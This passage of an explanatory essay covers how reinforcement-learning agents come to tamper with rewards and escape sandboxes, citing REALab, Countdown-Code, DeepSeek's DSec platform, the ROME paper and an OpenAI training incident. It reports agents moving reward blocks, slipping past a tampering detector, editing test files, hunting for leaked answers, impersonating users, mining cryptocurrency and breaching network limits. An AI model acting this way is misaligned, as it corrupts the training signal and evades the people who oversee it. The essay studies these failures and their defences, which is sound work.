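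In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. All the Q-learning agents passed, because when an agent moves between copies, the state it finds no longer depends on its own last action.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network picked the top article, and the user clicked on an article. If the top article suited the user, users of that type visited more often. Their interest in the top article's topic grew, whatever that topic was. The network learned to predict clicks by supervised learning. In the PBT version, the program compared 20 such networks by accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst with copies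 of the best, without changing any hyperparameters.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed sooner, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Some of this could be a side effect of learning faster, because a better predictor chooses more appealing articles and so changes its audience more. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. The networks trained with PBT changed their users more than ordinary networks did above about 60 percent accuracy, but less below it. This is evidence that selection favoured changing the users, but it is weaker than the evidence from the unit tests, where only one behaviour could improve later scores. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the audience began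 as a roughly even mix of users and that mix changed faster than the users' interests.

Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes under PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging. Once each copy has a different audience, the best predictions for one may be wrong for another. The remedy therefore depends on the environments staying similar, which is hard to ensure when learners can change them.

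### Learning across episodes

An outer loop can also use gradient descent instead of copying. In meta-reinforcement learning, it trains a policy that can itself learn from experience. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state, a kind of short-term memory, from one step to the next. The program draws a random MDP and lets the agent play several episodes in it, which make up a trial. Unlike the Atari policy, this one receives its last action, the reward and the end-of-episode flag as inputs. The program keeps the hidden state when episodes reset and clears it only at the end of the trial.

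The weights stay fixed during a trial, so the agent has to store whatever it learns about the new MDP in its hidden state. An ordinary policy-gradient method then changes the weights to increase the total reward of the whole trial. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this implicitly rewards exploration, because finding out early how the MDP works raises the reward in later episodes.

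This changes the answer in the Breakout example. If the second episode belongs to the same trial, and B helps because of what the agent remembers, the gradient covers both episodes, so training favours B. Carlsmith's incentivized episode then lasts the whole trial. The update to θ still comes after the trial, so an action gets no credit for improving that update.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a rule derived from optimal play in a related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's training method, not from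 what the network could represent.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to a language model. The model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection, which stays in its input along with the record of the attempt. The return for an action in attempt n is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ γ_trajᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from that action to the end of its own attempt, and the sum runs over the returns g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ of all later attempts m. The cross-episode discount γ_traj is 0.6. If success is worth 1 whenever it comes, an action in the first attempt earns 0.6 for a success in the second and 0.36 for one in the third.

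Suppose guessing solves a puzzle 30 percent of the time on every attempt, while exploring solves nothing at first but raises the chance to 90 percent on each later attempt. Under ordinary training, guessing on the first attempt is worth 0.3 and exploring is worth 0. With the cross-episode return, guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.36 × 0.3, or about 0.48, and exploring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.9, or about 0.57, so the model now has an incentive to explore.

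Using the small model Qwen3-4B, Jiang and colleagues report success rates higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's by 11 percentage points in Sokoban (a box-pushing game), 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. *MAGE* (2026) combines multi-episode training with a population of agents to teach language models to exploit a variety of opponents, and reports that the skill carried over to new opponents.

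In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, each attempt begins from the same initial state, so an attempt can help the next one only through the text in the model's input. If a sandbox kept its files between attempts, the cross-episode return would also reward the model for leaving itself useful files or making the task easier. The model could then learn to exploit incomplete resets, which ordinary training treats as a source of noise.

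### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers run an outer loop by hand when they save several checkpoints, test them and keep the best. Jaderberg and colleagues did this even for the baseline in their image generator experiments, picking the best model by score after training. This selection can favour behaviour whose benefit came at any point in training, because its horizon is the whole run.

Selecting once is much weaker than selecting repeatedly. Suppose one checkpoint in a hundred has some trait, and any checkpoint with the trait beats any without it. If the checkpoints are independent, the best of 10 will have the trait about 10 percent of the time, and the best of 100 about 63 percent of the time. Now suppose a fifth of a PBT population has the trait, these learners always rank at the top, and gradient descent leaves the trait alone. Each round replaces another fifth of the population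 with copies of them, so every learner has the trait after four rounds. Checkpoints from a single run also resemble each other, because each continues training from the previous one, so developers have less variation to select from.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalises the argument in its behavioral selection model. It expects AI systems to have cognitive patterns, such as motivations, that lead to behaviour which causes those patterns to be selected. In this account, developers' choices matter alongside the gradient because they determine which weights have any influence after training. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of motivation that would do equally well. A model might seek influence through deployment, something that leads directly to that influence, or a further goal that deployment would serve. It might instead have a patchwork of other motives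 that happen to produce the same behaviour. If all of these motivations produce the same test results, developers cannot tell them apart by choosing the checkpoint with the best results.

It is unclear how much this matters for current language models. Krueger and colleagues found that the hidden incentive needed frequent selection and large populations, whereas developers choose checkpoints infrequently and from few candidates. Full PBT also takes a lot of compute, since every learner is a separate model in training, and Jaderberg and colleagues got unreliable results with ten learners or fewer. The direct evidence comes from a policy with one parameter and a network with one hidden layer. Redwood Research's argument is theoretical. Jiang and colleagues and *MAGE* report gains in task performance, which do not show whether language models learn to change their own later inputs.

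Training across episodes avoids the extra compute needed to train a population of models. Jiang and colleagues compared eight groups of three attempts per task with 24 independent attempts under ordinary training, so both methods used the same number of rollouts per update. A developer can therefore lengthen the horizon over which a model's actions are credited by changing how the attempts are linked and how the return is calculated, without training a second model.

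## REALab, a simulator with the reward signal inside the world

An outer loop can credit an agent for effects that ordinary training ignores, but it does not let the agent alter the reward signal. In Breakout, the emulator passes the reward to the main program, and no joystick movement can change the number on the way. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that feedback, meaning information that guides learning, such as rewards or demonstrations, always reaches the learner unaltered. Their simulator, built at DeepMind and also called REALab, drops this assumption.

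Kumar and colleagues' motivating example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant can raise the ratings by being more useful, or by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy, for instance by getting the user addicted to games. The user is both the source of the reward and part of the world the assistant acts on. They use the term "tampering" for interference with the source of feedback.

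### Rewards stored in blocks

REALab's tasks take place in a three-dimensional world where the agent moves around and picks up apples. A program called the feedback provider calculates the reward and stores it in a register, which is a physical object in the same world. The learner receives whatever number the register shows.

The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To store a reward, the feedback provider places the offset block at the right distance from where the base block originally stood. But the reading depends on where both blocks are now, and the agent can push, carry or throw them like any other object. Moving the offset block changes only one reading, because the provider repositions that block at the next step, while moving the base block makes every later reading in the episode wrong by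 the same amount.

### The corrupt feedback decision process

A corrupt feedback Markov decision process describes this formally. It starts from an ordinary MDP, whose reward function r defines the task and serves only to evaluate the agent. To this it adds a set of queries that the agent can submit, a set of possible feedback values and a corruption function c. The designer of the agent separately chooses a feedback function δ. One step works as follows:

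1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ.
2. The feedback provider calculates the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to state Sₜ₊₁.
4. The learner receives D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁).

In standard reinforcement learning, the query is the action itself and δ = r. With a secure channel, c returns its last input unchanged, so the learner receives r.

Suppose the base block originally stood at position 20, and the agent has pushed it to 15. The agent now picks up an apple worth a true reward of r = 1, so δ returns 1 and the provider places the offset block at 20 + 1 = 21. The register reads 21 − 15 = 6, which the learner receives as its reward. At the next step, the agent earns no true reward, so the provider places the offset block at 20 and the learner receives 20 − 15 = 5.

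The push therefore adds 5 to every later reward reading in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total gain is almost 500 in a long episode, compared with 1 for an apple. The policy gradient credits the push with the whole amount. The derivation of the policy gradient still holds, because the physics of the blocks does not depend on the weights θ. But the trainer now estimates the gradient of the total reading, which no longer equals the total reward.

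### Three agents on one task

In the task Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved after training:

- The reward learner receives the change in its score at each step through the register. It went straight to the blocks and carried them to new places, ignoring the apples.
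- The imitation learner receives the action that a skilled demonstrator would take, encoded as a number. It gathered apples and ignored the blocks, with somewhat lower returns than the demonstrator. In theory it could have jammed the register at a constant value, which would make the "demonstrator" easy to imitate, but it did not.
- The value-advice learner receives an estimate of how good its chosen action is in the long run, and maximises this number at each step separately. It gathered apples until one of them brought it right next to a register, then picked up the register and carried it.

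The value-advice learner's behaviour follows from its short horizon. Walking across the room to a block does not raise any reading along the way, so training does not reward the walk. Once the agent is beside the block, a single action raises the next reading.

These are qualitative observations from videos of the agents. The measurements come from a companion paper by the same group, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The paper counts an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differ by more than 10, so a true reward of 1 observed as 6 would not count. The table gives averages over 5,000 test episodes for fully trained agents. In the approval rows, the agent learns from ratings of its actions, as the value-advice learner does.

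| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner, reward read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same learner, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

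The first two rows use the same base agent on the same task, but differ in whether the reward passes through the blocks on its way to the learner. With the secure reward, the agent earned a return of 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, although it gained nothing from this. When the reward passed through the blocks, the agent's true return fell to 1.0, while the returns it observed were roughly 300 times as large as in the secure version.

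A standard simulator gives the agent no way to tamper with its reward, so a learning method that would tamper gets the same result there as one that wouldn't. A developer who tested this method only in such a simulator would see the 14.8 and might call the method safe. But that result shows only that the method can learn the task, not what it will learn when the agent can tamper. The policy trained on the secure reward stayed harmless when there were blocks in the room, so the danger comes from training on a reward the agent can change.

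Uesato and colleagues tried to fix this with a penalty, using the detector in the third row. They trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted its estimate from the reward, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering went above one half. The detector caught every tampering episode of a reward learner trained without it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. It took longer to discover tampering than the agent without a detector, but eventually tampered about as often.

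### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose changing which action gets the credit, without moving the blocks. Their method starts from approval feedback, in which δ(s, k) rates how good action k would be in state s, including its later consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent can maximise it one step at a time, with a discount factor of 0. As with value advice, this removes the agent's incentive to seek out a register but not its incentive to use one nearby.

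To remove that second incentive, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out the first, a, and the supervisor rates the second, k. The update then changes only the probability of k:

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇log π(k | s; θ)

where d̃ is the observed rating. If carrying out a shifts the register, the shift affects the rating of whatever k happens to be, so tampering does not earn credit for itself.

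Suppose the agent can gather an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or move a block, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 5 to the reading. Let the policy choose each with probability 0.5, set by one parameter, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for gathering and −0.5 for moving the block. Under ordinary approval, the learner observes 1 after gathering and 5 after moving the block, and the expected gradient is

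0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 5 = −1

which makes gathering less likely. Under decoupled approval, the agent moves the block half the time whatever the query is, so the average reading is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for a query about gathering and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for a query about moving the block. The expected gradient is

0.5 × 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 2.5 = 0.25

An agent with secure ratings would get the same gradient. In the general proof, the shift does not depend on k, so it cancels out on average, as a baseline does.

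Q-learning needs an additional correction because its running averages pool data from periods when the agent followed different policies. This pooling also misled Krueger and colleagues' agents. Queries about tampering are most common in periods when inflated readings are also most common, so the averages make tampering look good. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely makes. In a small test problem, 98 percent of runs with the correction favoured the right action at least four-fifths of the time, compared with 15 percent of runs without it.

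The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the reading whatever the query is. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. An action can violate the assumption by raising its own ratings in particular, as when an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded is good. Some such assumption is necessary, because an unrestricted corruption function could replace every rating with the same number and leave nothing to learn from.

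A second difficulty is getting good ratings. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the secure reward. A human supervisor would have to rate actions that the agent never carried out, and foresee their consequences. The results show that the agent can learn from good ratings sent through a channel it can disturb, but they don't show how to get such ratings for a task that no network has already learned from a secure reward.

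Most of the improvement on Unlock Door also came before decoupling. Approval with a policy gradient reduced tampering from 78 to 18 percent, and decoupling reduced it to 6 percent. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the supervisor also disapproved of tampering, ordinary approval alone reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to 1 percent.

Uesato and colleagues found that imitation, which looked safe in the three-agent comparison, earned lower returns when the demonstrator's actions passed through the blocks. Depending on the method, returns fell to about a half or a quarter of what they were with secure feedback. Random movements often knocked a block out of place, and the learner then copied the wrong action for the rest of the episode, even though training gave it no evident incentive to disturb the blocks.

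### How far the agent's reach extends

In REALab, the reward is both within the agent's reach and credited, but the other three operations are out of reach. The agent can push blocks that hold feedback, but no object lets it change its weights or restore an old checkpoint, and it can trigger a reset only by finishing the task. Kumar and colleagues call the platform partially embedded for this reason, and note that the agent cannot alter its source code or internal activations. Other designs, including the earlier simulator Botworld, let the environment alter the learner.

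The reward learner also doesn't need much of a self-model to tamper. It only has to learn that carrying a block is followed by high rewards, and it can learn this without representing the blocks as part of its own training.

How often an agent tampers depends partly on where the experimenters put the blocks. Agents can solve the tasks without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the distance until the agents discovered it, so the 78 percent is not an estimate of how often agents would tamper elsewhere. They expect tampering to be harder to avoid in real tasks, because an assistant that must talk to its user to do its job is always close to the source of its feedback. They recommend REALab as a test that can show that a method fails to prevent tampering, but cannot prove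 that it succeeds.

They also grant that careful engineering can make the secure feedback assumption true. In most simulators, the reward channel is isolated from the simulated world, and robots often work in a separate area from the computers that calculate their rewards. Where this isolation is possible, the standard mathematics describes the reward correctly.

### A grader in the workspace

For a language model that writes code, the counterpart of a movable block is a test file it can edit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small task of this kind, modelled on a pattern that other researchers had reported in production training. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and can edit both. Training rewards the model if the solution it returns passes the test it returns. A separate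 check, never used in training, measures whether the model solved the original puzzle. These two scores correspond to the observed and true rewards in REALab.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to earn the reward by altering the files, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that had not altered the files and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2 percent of these solutions cheated, and they had stayed in the data because the filter kept everything that passed the editable test. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated, but two other fine-tuned models cheated in more than 96 percent of final test cases. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning one of those two, it hardly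 cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

The few cheating examples seem to have had the same effect as moving REALab's blocks closer to the apples. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and most of these models did not try the shortcut often enough until they had seen it. An exposed reward does not guarantee tampering, but a small amount of contaminated data was enough to end the good behaviour of some of the six models.

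In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison from the first two rows of the REALab table on this task. They used a model with three billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on data with 10 percent cheating. When they trained it on the editable test, the gap between its observed and true success rates was over 96 percentage points, so it solved at most 4 percent of the puzzles. With a secure test, the same method led to a true success rate of around 60 percent.

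The task is artificial in that the model answers in a single turn and its tampering is easy to detect by comparing the files with the originals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, raises a similar concern about earlier work in which models learned to rewrite their own reward functions. Those models did so at a rate below 1 percent in new environments, and only after training on a specially designed sequence of tasks. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, by contrast, the stronger model had produced the cheating examples unprompted.

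Isolation also works for language models, though it slows them down. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) gave agents machine learning projects in workspaces that included the scoring code. The agents tried to interfere with the scoring in about half of the episodes. Locking the code eliminated these attempts and increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent.

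## Language model agents trained in sandboxes

Locking the scoring code protects one part of an agent's workspace. Companies that train language model agents at scale also keep the whole workspace on separate machines from the trainer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese company DeepSeek has used for this since its V3.2 model.

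An agent in one of these sandboxes can run shell commands, edit files, install software, start services and operate a browser. The Atari player couldn't interfere with its own training because it had only a few harmless actions, but this agent's actions aren't limited in that way. Engineers instead use separate machines, permissions and network filters to enforce the boundary between the agent and its training, and they also include that boundary in the formula that updates the weights.

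### A rollout in DeepSeek's pipeline

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a software repository. One rollout goes roughly as follows:

1. The training framework requests a sandbox and specifies its contents, its share of processor and memory, and the outside services it may contact.
2. The platform picks a machine and assembles the sandbox from stored layers: an operating system, the repository and a set of tools.
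3. The model, which runs on GPU servers, writes some reasoning and a command. The sandbox runs the command, and the output joins the model's input for the next turn.
4. When the model has finished, the framework scores the rollout from exit codes, printed output, the share of tests that pass or a verifier written for the task.
5. The trainer uses the scored rollouts to update the weights, and the platform reclaims the sandbox.

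Huang and colleagues treat any code a model writes as untrusted, so their network separates the trusted GPU servers from the sandboxes. The only permitted path between them is a gateway that handles every request to create a sandbox, run a command or read its output. In normal operation, an agent can influence the trainer only through the text of its rollouts and the results of its tests.

One unit of the platform has nearly 160 machines. On a typical day it serves about 3 million sandboxes, with up to 380,000 running at once, or about 2,400 per machine. A machine can run this many because each sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next command. About 90 percent of sandboxes use an average of 5 percent or less of the processor capacity they request. The median container lasts 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

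Crowding also means that several rollouts run on the same machine. Most of the sandboxes are containers or microVMs. Containers share an operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, while a microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Agents also build many of these environments. A builder agent sets up a repository and its tools, then saves the disk as a snapshot, which the platform can restore to start other rollouts. In MDP terms, the builder writes part of ρ₀, the distribution of starting states. Builders and the agents in training use separate accounts, and the platform removes leftover data before it packs a snapshot. Without this cleaning, a builder could leave a reference answer in the files and raise later agents' rewards, even if the builder received no reward for doing so.

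### The boundary inside the loss

In Breakout, actions are joystick codes and observations are pictures, so the trainer can't mix them up. A language model's actions and observations are both made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the end of a rollout, the prompt, the model's reasoning, its commands and the tools' output form one sequence. The model assigns a probability to every token in that sequence, including those it did not write.

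The trainer therefore keeps a mask, a list with a 1 for each token that the model generated and a 0 for each token that came from elsewhere. For a group of G rollouts of the same task, the update in its simplest form follows

ĝ = (1/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ ∇log π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ; θ)

Here yᵢₜ is token t of rollout i, hᵢₜ is all the text before it, mᵢₜ is the mask and Âᵢ is the advantage of the whole rollout. Practical versions add PPO's clipping and often divide by the number of tokens.

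The mask keeps the environment's transition probabilities out of the gradient, as in the derivation for Breakout. A sandbox's real probability of printing "2 tests failed" doesn't depend on θ, but the network's estimate of that probability does. Leaving the estimate in the sum would add a term that isn't part of the policy gradient. The model would learn to assign higher probability to output that tends to accompany success, such as a line reporting that all tests passed, but this wouldn't help it make the tests pass.

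Now suppose the model makes four attempts at the bug, and the tests pass in the first and the fourth. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean μ is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation σ is also 0.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) sets each advantage to (r − μ)/σ, leaving out the small constant ε:

- for the successful attempts, (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1;
- for the failed attempts, (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

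The four advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that computes σ by dividing by G − 1 gets about ±0.87.) The update makes the model's own tokens more probable in the first and fourth attempts and less probable in the other two. It gives the tools' output no weight. If all four attempts had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

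Every token the model wrote in the first attempt gets the same +1, whether it belonged to the fix or to a pointless detour. If a detour has no effect on the reward, its contributions to the gradient cancel on average over many groups, by the same argument that lets a trainer subtract a baseline. When the model does something only a few times, the cancellation is imprecise, and luck can make a useless habit more common.

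Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) give a small public example in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on puzzles that require breaking a cipher to recover a hidden string. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles, with up to four calls to a Python server per attempt. The rewards were 1.0 for the right answer, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for the correct answer format. Over about 250 steps, the share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose from 10 to 30 percent.

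Early in training, Muzsai and colleagues' model often wrote a valid tool call and then made up an answer without running the code, so they added a penalty for inventing a tool's output. Under a mask, an invented output counts as the model's own text even if it matches the real one word for word, because the mask depends only on where each token came from.

Their experiment also shows a side effect of dividing by σ. Suppose none of four attempts solves a hard puzzle, but two earn 0.8 for well-formed code that runs and two earn 0.3 because their code fails. The mean is 0.55 and σ is 0.25, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The update then reinforces writing any code that runs as strongly as it reinforced fixing the bug in the earlier example. Muzsai and colleagues found that models trained on hard puzzles learned to earn the minor rewards instead of solving them, so they trained only on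 easy puzzles.

### Freezing a rollout

DeepSeek's cluster often interrupts a training job to give its GPUs to another job, and this may happen halfway through a long rollout. In earlier versions of the pipeline, the program that passed messages between the model and the sandbox ran inside the training job and stopped with it, while the sandbox kept running. To recover, the framework reused the logged results of past commands, so that it didn't repeat commands whose effects would add up. Since V4.1, the program has run on the sandbox platform, so it also keeps running, and the training job reconnects to it after the interruption.

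The job's sandboxes would waste memory while it isn't using them, so the framework sends each one a request to pause. The platform pauses a container by freezing its processes and reclaiming their memory. It pauses a microVM by saving its memory and execution state in a snapshot and then shutting it down. Either kind of sandbox resumes when it receives its next command.

The model can observe very little of this. It computes nothing during the pause, and afterwards its input contains the same text as before, followed by the next output. A program inside the sandbox could detect more. A frozen container's clock keeps running, so two timestamps that should be seconds apart may differ by hours. The clock in a restored microVM may continue from the moment of the snapshot until something corrects it, and connections to other servers may have timed out. These traces reach the model only if a command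 prints them, and fixing an ordinary bug gives no reason to run one.

As in RadixArk's system, the weights can also change during a rollout, and Huang and colleagues note that rollouts may stop and resume across policy updates. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team working with Alibaba's cloud, describes how the team's training software suspends the rollouts, copies the new weights to the machines that generate text, and resumes the rollouts. The new weights then continue a transcript generated with older weights, and nothing in the text marks the change. The software discards a rollout if the current weights are too many versions ahead of those that began it, so the agent's actions in that rollout are neither reinforced nor discouraged.

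Unlike a checkpoint, a sandbox snapshot saves only the agent's surroundings, so an agent can wake up among yesterday's files with today's weights.

### What keeps the agent out

A shell command can refer to any file, device or network address, so the set of possible actions doesn't rule out access to the weights. The weights stay out of reach only as long as the network filters, permissions and virtual machines work. For Breakout, anyone could check the policy gradient's assumption about P by reading the emulator's list of actions, but in a sandbox the assumption depends on this security software, and a bug can make it false.

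Huang and colleagues report that some agents searched the platform's files and internal communication channels for leftover answers, or tried to pass off their own requests as the user's. After the engineers tightened access, one agent's attempt to read protected files corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents looked outside the sandbox for existing implementations of the code they were supposed to write.

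An agent that finds an answer this way can pass every test and receive the same +1 as an agent that solved the task honestly. The reward accurately records that the tests passed, but passing them no longer shows that the agent can do the task. In REALab, by contrast, the agent corrupted the feedback by changing the number on its way to the learner.

Agents also caused failures without looking for answers. One ran an ordinary text search over the whole file system, which read one of the kernel's own files and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel the agent was running on. In a security exercise, another agent crashed its kernel by running commands in its own container that were meant for a separate target machine. A third started a command that prints endlessly, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output.

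The two crashes are close to Yudkowsky's example of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head, except that they did not damage the model. Its weights are on the GPU servers, so a sandbox crash leaves them unchanged. In this respect the agent resembles the simulated robot that ruined its leg joints.

When a command crashes the agent's sandbox, what the policy learns depends on how the training framework handles the rollout. If the framework gives the rollout a reward of 0, the command gets a negative advantage whenever other attempts at the task succeed, and the training data contain evidence that commands can break the agent's machine. If the framework treats the crash as an infrastructure fault and drops the rollout, the data don't contain that evidence.

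A crash can also spread to other sandboxes that share the kernel. Huang and colleagues warn that failures can disrupt other tasks and that outages can corrupt reward signals. GRPO makes this worse because it scores attempts against each other. Suppose that in the earlier example something the agent does in the fourth attempt causes the first to fail. The rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The advantage of the fourth attempt rises from +1 to +1.73, so the update would reinforce the action that caused the failure. This case is hypothetical, and Huang and colleagues don't describe one like it, but it shows that sandboxes have to protect attempts from one another as well as protect the trainer from them.

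DeepSeek's main countermeasures are network rules for each task and limits on files and internal channels that apply even when the agent has administrator rights in the sandbox. Huang and colleagues say that these measures address only part of the problem, and that they keep hardening the platform as models change.

### Escaping the sandbox and altering the training

An agent that reaches the infrastructure around its sandbox does not by itself change its reward or weights. The machine that hosts the sandbox has no copy of the weights, and an external website has no connection to the optimizer. An agent can also change its reward from inside the sandbox, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did when they edited a test file in their own workspace.

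DeepSeek's report documents searches for answers and interference with the infrastructure. It contains no case of an agent altering its weights, a checkpoint or the trainer's reward code.

The evidence used to compute the reward is more exposed. The framework calculates the score from exit codes and test results produced in the sandbox, where the agent may have administrator rights. Huang and colleagues report attempts to interfere with the commands that the platform runs there, in some cases to get around checks. If such an attempt succeeded, the score would be wrong even though the scoring code was intact. By the definition used for graders and mark books, part of the reward computation is then within the agent's reach, but the gradient update is not.

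### ROME and the mining traffic

The most widely cited account of an agent leaving its sandbox during training is a few paragraphs in *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper. The paper presents ROME, an open model trained on more than a million recorded trajectories to write software and use tools. It describes a pipeline much like DeepSeek's, with separate stages for rollout, reward and training.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected badly configured network controls or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times and in several runs. When the researchers matched the firewall's timestamps against their own records, the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent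 was calling tools and running code. According to the paper, the researchers found in the model's logs that the agent had initiated the calls that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the company's cloud. In another, it mined cryptocurrency on GPUs provisioned for the project, which took computing power away from training. The prompts included no instruction to do either, and the tasks did not require them. The team calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning.

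That phrase combines two claims. A behaviour is instrumental if it helps the agent achieve something else. Network access could be instrumental for a coding agent, since DeepSeek's agents looked for existing solutions on other servers. Mining is harder to explain this way, because the coins can't make a unit test pass and a task-based reward doesn't increase with a wallet's balance. "Side effect" fits mining better, but it doesn't explain where the behaviour came from.

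The mining may have been reinforced by chance. If a model happened to start a miner in a successful rollout, training would reinforce those tokens along with the rest, as in the GRPO example. ROME's trainer assigns credit to chunks of interaction instead of whole rollouts, which should reduce such accidents without ruling them out.

The behaviour may also predate reinforcement learning. ROME's earlier training used code from about a million public repositories and material from developer forums. A model trained on enough administration scripts can write commands for remote access and mining without being rewarded for it. To show that reinforcement learning was responsible, the team would need to compare how often the behaviour occurred before and after that stage of training.

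A third possible explanation is malicious code from outside. Agents that fix software also run other people's software, and a package with a hidden miner would produce the same traffic at the same moments. The matching timestamps are therefore good evidence against an intruder unconnected to the agent, but weak evidence against one whose code the agent ran. The statement that the agent initiated the calls doesn't rule this out, because installing a package is also a call. The team evidently considers this realistic, since the safety data it built afterwards includes tasks with malicious files and vulnerable dependencies planted in the repository.

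The account omits the commands, any counts, the wallet's owner and the model's version. It refers to reinforcement learning traces, but it appears in a section on how the team collected trajectories, some of which came from other models. It is reasonable to believe that code run by an agent produced the traffic, but there is much less evidence that optimisation produced the behaviour.

Whatever the cause, this was a failure of containment. Taking GPU time from training can slow the gradient updates, much as a stuck game of BattleZone wasted training time for the Atari learner, but it does not change what the updates compute. The paper describes no interference with the reward or the weights.

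The team responded by trying to change the policy as well as monitoring the network. It built tasks with hidden security traps, along with example solutions that avoid them, for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training on these tasks turns an uncredited side effect into a credited one, at least for the kinds of trap the team thought of.

### OpenAI's training run of 20 September 2026

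A better documented case arose at OpenAI in July, when its models gained internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new controls raise the computing cost of some parts of training by about 20 percent on average.

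IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, based on OpenAI's own report, describes an agent in a training run on 20 September that had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to work offline, using a stored copy of the web. The search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent's attempts to reach other search engines failed. It then inferred that the task might come from BrowseComp, a public benchmark for finding obscure facts, and searched the benchmark's data for the answer. It also found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the public internet.

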